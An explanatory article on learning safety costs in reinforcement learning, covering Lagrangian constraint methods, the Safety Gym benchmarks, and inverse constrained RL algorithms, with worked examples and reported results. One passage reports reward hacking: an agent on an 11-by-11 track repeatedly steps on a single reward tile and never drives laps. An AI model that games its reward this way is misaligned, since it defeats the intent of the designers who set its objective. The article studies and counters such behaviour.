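# Learning safety costs from observed behaviour and using them to penalise risky actions in reinforcement learning

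## Rewards, costs and where a safety signal can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend the approach for problems where scoring behaviour is easier than working out the best behaviour directly. The weakness of relying on a score is that the policy reflects only what the score counts. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed gets no reward for slowing down near people.

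One remedy is to assign a cost to dangerous behaviour. Someone must then define what counts as dangerous in terms a computer can evaluate at every step, which is often the hardest part. Researchers are therefore interested in learning the cost from behaviour, using what careful drivers never do, runs that a person has marked as unsafe, or the agent's own crashes.

### Maximising reward within a budget

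The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and, separately, a cost $c(s,a)$. The designer also fixes a budget $d$, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. The agent's problem is then to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

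Many papers shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor. Ray and colleagues instead used plain sums over episodes of 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1, and every other step had a cost of 0. The budget was 25, so their agents could make unsafe contact on an average of 25 steps per episode.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward may not prevent unsafe behaviour. The release post for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can look up the right fine beforehand. The agent learns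 unsafe behaviour if the fine is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

### How a multiplier turns the budget into a penalty

The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. It moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big],$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$. For any given $\lambda$ the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost takes $\lambda$ off the reward.

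Suppose an agent can take a risky action or a safe one. The risky action earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.3, say from a 30% chance of a collision with a cost of 1. The safe action earns 7 at no cost. If the penalty is the expected cost times a multiplier $\lambda$, the risky action is worth $10 - 0.3\lambda$ and the safe one is still worth 7. They tie at $\lambda = 10$ because the safe action gives up 3 units of reward to avoid 0.3 units of expected cost, a ratio of 10. When $\lambda$ exceeds 10, the agent prefers the safe action.

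Nobody has to work out that price in advance. After each batch of experience the algorithm measures the cost and applies the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a step size. Suppose the budget is zero, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. Every risky round lifts $\lambda$ by 0.3, it passes 10 on the 34th round, and from then on the agent plays safe and $\lambda$ stays where it is. A budget of 0.1 is more awkward. The best policy now takes the risky action one time in three, for an expected reward of 8. But a risky round lifts $\lambda$ by 0.2 and a safe round lowers it by 0.1, so $\lambda$ hovers around 10 while the agent flips between always risky and always safe. The average cost over many rounds does come to 0.1, although the agent never settles on the mixed policy.

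Large systems show similar swings. PPO-Lagrangian, the standard baseline in this field, applies the update above to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that changes the policy in small, capped steps. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that PPO-Lagrangian swung more visibly between strongly safe and strongly unsafe phases of training than a method that enforces the constraint at every policy update. A variant whose multiplier also responds to the current excess and its rate of change spent less time in the strongly unsafe region.

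The right multiplier also varies greatly between problems. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks. The multiplier that just met a given budget differed between tasks, and between budgets within one task. No automatic update rule was consistently best. Using a learned cost with these methods brings the same sensitivity, so a poor final policy does not by itself show that the learned cost was wrong.

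### A safe average and an unsafe run

The budget $d$ limits an average over trajectories. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that each realised trajectory stays within $d$. With a budget of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, a policy that avoids every hazard in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth inside one meets the budget exactly. A policy that spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode also meets it exactly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes more generally that a cumulative budget can allow violations in all trajectories, and favours requiring the whole trajectory to remain in a safe set.

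If the budget for expected total cost is zero, costly trajectories must have probability zero, because costs cannot be negative. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a hard constraint. A larger budget gives a soft constraint, under which some trajectories may exceed the budget as long as the expected total does not. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter formulation for budgets above zero, in which the total cost must stay under the budget with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) motivates this formulation with aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be good enough. It aims to meet this requirement by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can depend on how much is left.

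All of this concerns the ideal solution, but the results of actual training also vary from run to run. On one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 400, ten training runs with a fixed multiplier averaged a cost of about 284, with a standard deviation of about 428. The average is below the limit, but some of the trained policies probably exceed it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train against a tighter limit than the one they need.

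### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on safety costs comes from one family of simulated environments. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built the original, Safety Gym. A robot moves through a cluttered arena to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot is Point (which turns and drives on a plane), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (a quadruped). The clutter includes hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

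Ji and colleagues at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 as the successor to Safety Gym, whose physics interface was no longer supported. It adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant", camera-based and multi-agent tasks, and velocity tasks in which the robot earns more reward for moving faster but must respect a speed constraint. Spoor and colleagues describe it as one of the most widely used and standardised benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

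The suite is useful for studying learned costs because it provides reward and cost as separate signals. An experimenter can hide the true cost, which defines safety in the experiment, have the learner infer a cost from behaviour, and then use the true cost to check how safe the trained policy is.

PPO-Lagrangian's results show what an agent can do when it receives the true cost. On the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report 98% less cost than plain PPO and 45% less reward. Navigation is harder. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, PPO-Lagrangian came close to the cost budget but kept only 24% of plain PPO's return, and with the quadruped it got almost no return. When Ray and colleagues ran plain PPO on the quadruped, it learned to walk and scored well, so the failure came from having to learn to walk and avoid hazards together. An agent may therefore learn a cautious but useless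 policy even when the cost is perfect.

### Who writes the cost?

In a simulator, the cost for a hazard can be written in one line of code because the programmer placed the circular hazard and knows its radius. The cost is harder to specify on a real road. Liu and colleagues use the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between cars is smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and larger when traffic is fast or sparse or the road is wet. An experienced driver follows this rule without being able to state it as a formula.

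Ray and colleagues address the criticism that their constrained approach may only move the specification problem from one function to another, since a constraint still needs a cost function and errors in that function could make an agent unsafe. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that splitting instructions into "do"s and "don't"s might make the "don't"s easier to learn and reuse.

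Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reject the split. If designing a cost is as hard as designing a reward, they argue, a second signal and a new learning objective only add work, and the better course is one reward with the right penalty in it. They ask for the smallest penalty on unsafe end states that makes the optimal policy minimise its chance of reaching them, whatever the task rewards are. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

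$$\bar R_{\min} = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ bound the task reward. The diameter, $D$, is the longest expected time to finish from any state under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability, $C$, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic world and falls towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. By their theorem, a reward below this value at unsafe states makes the optimal policy safe, and a reward above it does not.

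Their smallest example shows why task length matters. An agent loses 1 point per step and can either end the episode quickly by walking into an unsafe state or take a longer route to the goal. If the loss for entering the unsafe state is 1, walking into it is optimal. The goal route is optimal only if that loss exceeds 2.

Computing $D$ and $C$ exactly is impractical in large problems, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values that the agent has learned to expect, and applies it whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a modified Safety Gym navigation task in which any collision ends the episode. Two constrained methods, each with a cost limit of zero, still converged to policies that often crashed. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lost some reward. This is decent evidence that a cost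 limit of zero does not guarantee zero accidents. It is weaker evidence against separate costs in general, because the theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad.

ROSARL also has to be told which states are unsafe, because its algorithm contains the line "if the next state is unsafe". It removes the need to choose the size of the penalty, much as the Lagrange multiplier does in a different way, but it doesn't identify the unsafe states. Methods that learn from observed behaviour try to identify them.

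### Four indicators of risk

A risk indicator is a feature of observed behaviour that a researcher takes as evidence that a state or action is unsafe. An inferred cost is a function, learned from such indicators, that gives the degree of danger of an action in a given state. Four indicators supply nearly all the material:

- What competent agents avoid. If skilled drivers never take a profitable shortcut, there may be a rule against it; inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such rules from demonstrations. The inference assumes that the demonstrators knew the rule and would have gained by breaking it.
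- What an evaluator labels unsafe. A person or program marks states or whole runs. A label on a whole run leaves open which step caused it.
- What an evaluator ranks worse. The evaluator compares two runs and picks the safer one. Comparisons are often easier to give than labels, but a ranking alone does not say whether the better run was safe enough.
- What precedes an accident. The agent records its own failures and learns which situations tend to lead to them, for instance with a safety critic, a learned estimate of future cost or accident risk. Somebody must still define the accident, and the agent must have some, at least in simulation.

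### Five ways the conditions can change

Learning a cost function takes data and effort, so the case for having a separate one depends partly on whether it can be reused. Ray and colleagues conjecture that costs will transfer better than rewards. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. They report no transfer experiment to support this. Transfer here means reusing an inferred cost without relearning it, and the conjecture could hold for some of the following changes and fail for others.

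| What changes | What that means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | The agent earns reward for something else among the same dangers | From reaching a goal to pushing a box, with the same hazards |
| Body | A different robot does the task | From Point to the ant |
| Dynamics | The same action has different effects | The floor becomes slippery |
| Layout | Goals and dangers stand in other places | A new arrangement of hazards |
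| Domain | The whole setting is different | From a simulator to a physical robot |

In the striking-a-human example, only the task reward changes. If the robot's body changes, a cost that takes joint angles as input has no meaning for a robot with different joints, while a cost that takes only position might carry over. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that task, environment and body can change together in robotics, which makes it difficult to identify what needs adapting. Safety Gymnasium makes it easy to vary the task, robot and layout one at a time, but it offers little help with the move to the physical world. Its developers, Ji and colleagues, warn that results from the suite may carry over poorly to complex real applications.

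## Inferring forbidden actions from what a careful agent avoids

When a skilled agent keeps passing up an easy gain, the easy option may be dangerous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is the shorter route, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there to arrive quickly takes the lower bridge, and the lion attacks it in the real world. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. A learner that watches the expert and knows that the reward favours short trips can infer that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge, even if it never finds out what the reason is.

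Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this inference. Given a simulator or model of the environment, the nominal reward (the reward for the task alone) and demonstrations from agents that obeyed the unknown rule, the learner looks for the state-action pairs that the rule forbids. Anwar and colleagues justify assuming that the reward is known by arguing that most reward functions combine a task with a list of things not to do, and that the task part is often easy to write down.

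### How a detour becomes evidence

To treat a detour as evidence, the learner needs a model of how demonstrators choose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took theirs from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring rewards from behaviour. In a world without chance, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs is

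$$P(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ contains no pair in } C, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total nominal reward. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ describes how reliably the demonstrator chooses high-reward trajectories. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best trajectory available.

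Suppose that the lower bridge gives a total reward of $-4$, the upper bridge gives $-8$, and $\beta$ is 1. If nothing is forbidden, the probability of the upper bridge is

$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-4} + e^{-8}} \approx 0.018 .$$

Three independent demonstrations that all use the upper bridge then have a likelihood of $0.018^3$, or about 6 in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, the upper bridge is the only route and the likelihood is 1, about 170,000 times higher.

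The same reasoning applies to any number of routes. Forbidding a state-action pair removes every trajectory that passes through it and redistributes their probability among the rest. If this removes none of the demonstrations, they all become more likely. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the constraint that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration.

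The strength of the evidence depends heavily on $\beta$, because a detour is strong evidence of a rule only if the demonstrator would rarely take it without one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the demonstrator is close to indifferent and takes the upper bridge 40% of the time even if nothing is forbidden. Three such trips have a likelihood of 0.065 without a prohibition, so the prohibition makes them only about 15 times more likely.

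A single lapse has the opposite effect. If one of the three demonstrators crosses the lower bridge, any constraint set that forbids that bridge gives the data a likelihood of zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs every demonstration to respect the rule completely and may otherwise learn a weaker rule.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

Maximum likelihood is flawed here because forbidding something that no demonstrator did can never make the demonstrations less likely. The best-scoring constraint therefore forbids everything that does not appear in the demonstrations, and an agent under it could only copy what the demonstrators did.

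Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint set from small pieces. Each candidate constraint prohibits a single state, action or feature (a labelled property that several states or actions may share). In each round, the algorithm uses the current model to calculate what proportion of trajectories would violate each candidate at least once. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, it selects the one with the largest proportion. It then checks how much closer adding this constraint brings the predicted trajectories to the demonstrated ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, the algorithm rejects the candidate and stops.

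Adding a third route to the goal, worth $-11$, shows how the threshold works. The demonstrators still use the $-8$ route every time. Forbidding the $-4$ route reduces the divergence from about 4.02 to 0.05, and forbidding the $-11$ route as well would remove the remaining 0.05. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the algorithm forbids the $-4$ route but not the $-11$ route. This is sensible, because a demonstrator would hardly ever choose the $-11$ route anyway.

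Choosing one prohibition at a time also takes much less computation than comparing all combinations, whose number grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry prove that this greedy method removes at least 63% of the probability that the best combination of the same size would remove.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, with 100 demonstrations drawn from the maximum-entropy model itself, the algorithm correctly found prohibited features, actions and states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so hardly any agent would have made that move even if it were legal. Demonstrations reveal a rule only if breaking it would have helped with the demonstrated task. The missing ban would become important if the inferred constraints were transferred to a task with the goal in the upper left.

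With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the demonstrations closely, but many were false. More demonstrations reduced the false positives, as expected when the demonstrators follow the model exactly.

Scobee and Sastry then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, and divided the floor into one-foot squares. They learned the nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, although the squares it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were free. Lowering the threshold to find the missing squares would have risked marking more free ones.

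### Replacing the list with a classifier

A list of forbidden state-action pairs is practical on a grid, but a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also needs to know the probability of every transition. Anwar and colleagues removed both limitations by replacing the list with a neural network, $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, that rates each action in a given state between 0 and 1. A rating near 1 means the action is probably allowed in that state. The inferred cost of a step is $1 - \zeta_\theta(s,a)$, and the rating of a trajectory is the product of the ratings of its steps.

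The network's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely, which is approximately

$$\underset{\tau \in D}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau)\;-\;\underset{\tau \in S}{\text{average}}\; g(\tau), \qquad \text{where } g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the logarithm of a trajectory's rating. $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $S$ is a sample of trajectories from a policy trained to maximise nominal reward under the current inferred cost. The first term raises the ratings of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the ratings of what the policy did. These effects cancel in states that both visit equally often, and the ratings fall where the policy goes but the demonstrators do not.

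This method compares the demonstrations with trajectories from the current policy, so the comparison changes as the policy learns, whereas ordinary classification would use a fixed set of other trajectories. In the bridge example, the first policy takes the lower bridge and the demonstrators do not, so the rating of that bridge falls. After retraining under the new cost, the policy takes the upper bridge. Its trajectories now resemble the demonstrations, and the ratings stop changing. The method gets no direct evidence about places that neither the policy nor the demonstrators visit.

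With few demonstrations, the network could still learn to forbid everything unfamiliar. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting:

$$-\,\delta \sum_{\tau} \big|1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big| .$$

The sum runs over the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every rating below 1 reduces the objective, so the network should forbid something only when forbidding it explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty. The regulariser serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold, and someone must also choose its strength.

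The policy step uses the Lagrange multiplier method with proximal policy optimisation. The rule is meant to be a hard constraint, which would require a budget of zero. No policy could meet that budget because the network never outputs exactly 1, so Anwar and colleagues use a very small one. Training a new policy after every change to the network would be slow, so the algorithm makes up to ten network updates on the same trajectories. It reweights each step by the ratio of its new rating to its old one, and stops early if the updated cost implies a policy too different from the one that produced the trajectories. Both the reweighting and the early stopping proved important in tests on one of the robots.

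The derivation gives the policy a bonus for varied behaviour so that its trajectories follow the maximum-entropy distribution, but Anwar and colleagues report a bonus of 0.0 in all their experiments. Their policies were therefore trained to maximise reward without the bonus, and the mathematical justification for the update holds only loosely.

### One wall and three robots

The first experiment used a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid. The designers meant the agent to drive clockwise and gave it a reward of 3 whenever it moved onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward alone stepped back and forth on one dollar tile and earned more than an agent that drove laps. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something the designer did not intend. From a single 200-step demonstration, the inverse method learned a constraint that led the agent to drive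 around the track. An inferred cost can therefore correct a bad reward as well as mark a physical danger.

The other experiments used two simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 18 numbers in its state, and Ant, a four-legged walker with 113. Both earned reward for distance covered in any direction, and both could move backwards more easily than forwards. The true cost, hidden from the learner, forbade every position with $x < -3$, which acted like a wall behind the robot. The learner received 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant.

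Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One was a plain classifier, trained once to separate demonstrations from the trajectories of an unconstrained agent. The other was a variant of GAIL, an imitation method that trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The variant added the logarithm of the network's rating to the nominal reward. Their method and the GAIL variant matched the expert's performance on the track and on the two robots, while the classifier did much worse.

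The difference between the two successful methods appeared when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraint learned from Ant on other robots without learning it again. They chose two:

- Ant-Broken is the same robot with two of its four legs disabled.
- Point is a simpler robot with a different task, moving anticlockwise in a circle 10 units from the origin. The circle crosses the forbidden region, so the constraint still matters.

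Ant's joint angles do not apply to Point, so for the test on Point, Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint network on the Ant data using only the robot's horizontal coordinates as input.

On both robots, agents trained with the inverse method's constraint reached expert-level performance, averaged over five training runs. Agents trained with the constraints from the plain classifier or the GAIL variant never broke the rule, but they earned even less reward than an agent trained with no constraint, whose episodes ended as soon as it broke the rule. Anwar and colleagues conclude that those two constraints were too restrictive. A network trained to recognise how Ant walks may well reject any other way of moving. Good performance on the original robot did not reveal this problem, so a learned cost needs testing on a new body before it is called transferable.

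The result is evidence of transfer across bodies, and in Point's case across task rewards too, but the test was close to the easiest possible. The rule was a straight line that depended on one coordinate and stayed in the same place, and the experimenters knew that position was the relevant input. Many safety rules also depend on speed and on how quickly a robot can stop. A careful agent avoids both the accident and the states from which it can no longer avoid the accident (the backward reachable tube), and those states differ between robots. Anwar and colleagues present learning curves but no table of final scores, so the remaining gap to the expert is hard to judge.

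### What the demonstrator must be like

The inference depends on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose there is no lion, but the expert dislikes heights and the lower bridge is worth $-12$ to her. She then takes the upper bridge with probability 0.98, and three such trips have a likelihood of 0.95. Her dislike explains the data almost as well as a prohibition does. A learner given a value of $-4$ for the lower bridge will still infer a prohibition, because a constraint is the only explanation its model allows. Habit, comfort and politeness also lead to detours that the nominal reward doesn't explain, and the algorithm treats each as a constraint. Deciding whether such a preference belongs in the reward or in the constraint is a separate problem, which demonstrations of several tasks can partly resolve.

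Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem in their walking experiment by first measuring how people moved without the obstacle. The nominal reward then already accounted for general walking habits, so any remaining difference in how people moved was probably due to the obstacle. This is a good design, but it requires a version of the task without the danger.

The demonstrator must also be good at the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested the 2021 method with human demonstrations. They steered simulated robots by keyboard through four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and recorded 40 runs per task with no safety violations. They tuned the method extensively on the first task, where the Point robot drives to goals among hazards, and reported two of the configurations.

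With one configuration, the trained agent had an average cost of 62.6 and a reward of 23.2. Proximal policy optimisation with the corresponding settings and no safety term had a cost of 61.0 and a reward of 23.6, so the inferred constraint made almost no difference. With the other configuration, the average cost was 42.8 and the reward was $-0.5$, so the robot was somewhat safer on average but did not do its task. The cost also varied greatly between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 35.4.

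The human data may help to explain this. On the first task, the human earned a reward of 11.4, while soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, earned 27.5 when trained without safety terms. The human earned less partly because they avoided hazards and presumably also because they steered slowly or imprecisely. The method cannot separate these two causes, so it may treat poor steering as deliberate caution.

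On another task, in which a car-like robot pushes a box, the human demonstrator scored 7.5 and unconstrained SAC only 1.5. The inverse method learns from the difference between the demonstrations and what a reward-maximising policy would do, so it needs a policy good enough to find the unsafe shortcuts that the human avoids. A policy that can barely push the box differs from the human in ways that have nothing to do with safety. This is an inference from the scores, and Papadopoulos and Vouros do not test it.

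Increasing the number of demonstrations to two, four and eight times the original mostly made performance worse, for the 2021 method and for nearly all the others. The researchers suggest that the demonstrator's style drifted over several days of recording, so that similar states appeared with different actions. Scobee and Sastry had found that more demonstrations reduced errors, but their demonstrations came from the same model that the algorithm assumed. People don't follow that model, and more recordings don't correct the mismatch.

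### Generating the forbidden behaviour in a model

The 2021 algorithm needs a policy that crosses the lower bridge before it can learn that the bridge is forbidden. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would repeatedly do what the method is supposed to prevent. Anwar and colleagues recognised that some systems, such as industrial plant controllers, are difficult even to simulate, and proposed learning from recorded data alone as future work.

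ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024, learns from two fixed datasets, one of expert behaviour and one from policies that may have broken the rule the expert follows. It looks for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's and treats that behaviour as probably forbidden. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that collecting the second dataset may be dangerous.

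Their own method, Counterfactual KKT, learns the constraint from safe demonstrations only. It has two sources of information. The first is a set of mathematical conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, that the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose that a robot earns more reward the further right it goes, so that $r = x$, and that every demonstration stops at $x = 3$. Going further would still pay. Stopping there can only be optimal if a constraint blocks the way. If the constraint has the form $c(x) = x - b \le 0$, with the boundary $b$ unknown, the conditions are

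$$-\frac{dr}{dx} + \lambda \frac{dc}{dx} = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0 .$$

The first gives $\lambda = 1$. The last then requires $c(3) = 0$, which puts the boundary at $b = 3$. If a cautious demonstrator had stopped at 2, this method would put the boundary at 2, so it also treats unexplained caution as a rule.

In a real control problem, an action also affects later states, so the conditions require a model of the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state from the demonstrated transitions. They first tested the method on problems where the form of the rule was known and only one number was missing, using a single demonstration for each robot. For a wall at $x = -3$, the method estimated $-2.98$ for HalfCheetah and $-2.05$ for Ant. ICSDICE, which was also given the form of the rule and had additional data, estimated $-1.23$ and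 $-3.99$. The direction of the error matters for safety because a wall at $-2.05$ takes away some safe space, while one at $-3.99$ lets the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden region.

If the form of the rule is unknown, a neural network represents the constraint, and the conditions at the demonstrated points provide little information about the rest of the space. The second source of information fills this gap. The algorithm takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered versions of the actions. It runs each version through the learned model and adds an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state. It then compares the total with what the demonstrator's own actions earn in the same model. If an altered version earns more, the algorithm labels it as forbidden and trains the constraint network to give it a positive average cost. In the bridge example,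 the algorithm would simulate a crossing of the lower bridge, find that it is faster, and treat it as forbidden, without any agent having to meet the lion.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this conclusion is correct given a perfect demonstrator, an exact model of the dynamics and an exact estimate of future reward. If the demonstration is the best allowed trajectory, no allowed alternative can earn more, so any alternative that does must break the rule at some step. If the demonstrator is decent but not optimal, some of the higher-earning alternatives are safe, and the method will mark them as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method with human demonstrators.

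In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. When robots planned routes with the maps learned by Counterfactual KKT, the share of time they spent in unsafe places was 43% to 76% lower than with ICSDICE.

The harder test used five simulated walking and running tasks, each with a rule hidden from the learner. The table gives the average number of rule-breaking steps in a 1,000-step episode. The last two columns give the share of rule-breaking states, first in the altered sequences that the algorithm kept and then in the benchmark's general collection of imperfect behaviour.

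| Task | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Unsafe states in kept sequences | Unsafe states in general collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 85% | 23% |
| Ant, joint limit | Combined joint speed at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% | 37% |
| Hopper | Foot angle within 0.3 of zero | 110.6 | 17.6 | 75% | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | No position behind $-3$ | 83.0 | 54.3 | 87% | 49% |
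| Walker, speed limit | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 97% | 74% |

Violations fell on every task. Reward rose on the joint-limited Ant and on Hopper, but safer behaviour earned somewhat less reward on the other three tasks. Results from ICSDICE varied widely over the ten training runs, but its advantage on the two Ant tasks and Hopper is large enough to be convincing. The agent still broke the rules on 5% of steps in HalfCheetah and 7% in Walker, so the method is far from enforcing a hard constraint.

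The phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's 200,000 transitions of imperfect behaviour, after removing those that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. This was a reasonable way to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair, but it means the experiments do not show that the method can produce a safe policy from safe demonstrations alone.

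The two sources of information also depend on each other. When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint on the altered sequences alone, it rejected every transition in the general collection, and the HalfCheetah agent earned essentially no reward. When they used only the optimality conditions, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. The altered sequences help distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour, and the demonstrations help set a useful boundary between the two.

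#### Errors in the model and in the reward

An inaccurate model could make a harmless action look profitable, or hide the benefit of a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues bound the effect of such errors by proving that a small change in the dynamics network's weights changes the inferred constraint by at most a roughly proportional amount. The bound holds only when the form of the constraint is known, and only close to the learned model. It does not cover the neural constraints in the table, and it gives no figure for how accurate a model must be.

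The neural version may be unreliable because its model learns only from expert actions, but the algorithm uses it to make predictions for very different ones. In the walking and running tasks, actions range from $-1$ to 1 and the random alterations have a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the altered action values are at one of the two limits. The predictions have to stay accurate for 24 such steps in a row.

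The last two columns of the table suggest that the model was good enough for these tasks. In every case, the kept sequences contained more unsafe states than the general collection. The evidence is strongest for the speed-limited Ant, where the share of unsafe states rose from 23% to 85%, and weaker for Walker, where most of the general collection was already unsafe. The long simulations were necessary for some rules. On HalfCheetah, no kept sequence broke the rule at its first step, but 83% had broken it by the last, because a changed action takes time to affect the robot's position.

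Errors in the reward had a more visible effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward formula with a neural approximation, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per episode on HalfCheetah and from 15.3 to 89.4 on the joint-limited Ant. The method uses the reward's gradients, which show how small changes affect the reward, and the approximation could get these wrong even when it predicted the reward's value well. Training the approximation to match the true reward's gradients too reduced violations to 51.1 on HalfCheetah and 67.0 on Ant. But supplying those gradients requires the true reward, so the test is better evidence that the known-reward assumption matters than that the method can work without it.

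### Treating unfamiliar states as suspect

Papadopoulos and Vouros take a different approach in their algorithm, SafeQIL. They object to multiplying safety ratings along a whole trajectory, as the 2021 method does, because a single doubtful step can give the entire run a low rating. An agent that has made one questionable move then has little reason to return to safety. Small doubts also compound, so a run of 500 steps rated 0.99 each has an overall rating of only 0.007.

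SafeQIL does not try to recover the rule. It trains a network $\phi(s)$ to estimate how likely it is that a state belongs among those in the demonstrations, and uses it to mix two kinds of reward:

$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1 - \phi(s)\big) \log \phi(s) .$$

In a state that looks just like the demonstrations, $\phi$ is close to 1 and the agent receives the normal task reward. If $\phi$ is 0.1, the agent receives a tenth of the task reward and a penalty of about 2.1. The agent regains the full reward by returning to familiar states, so it can learn to recover from a mistake.

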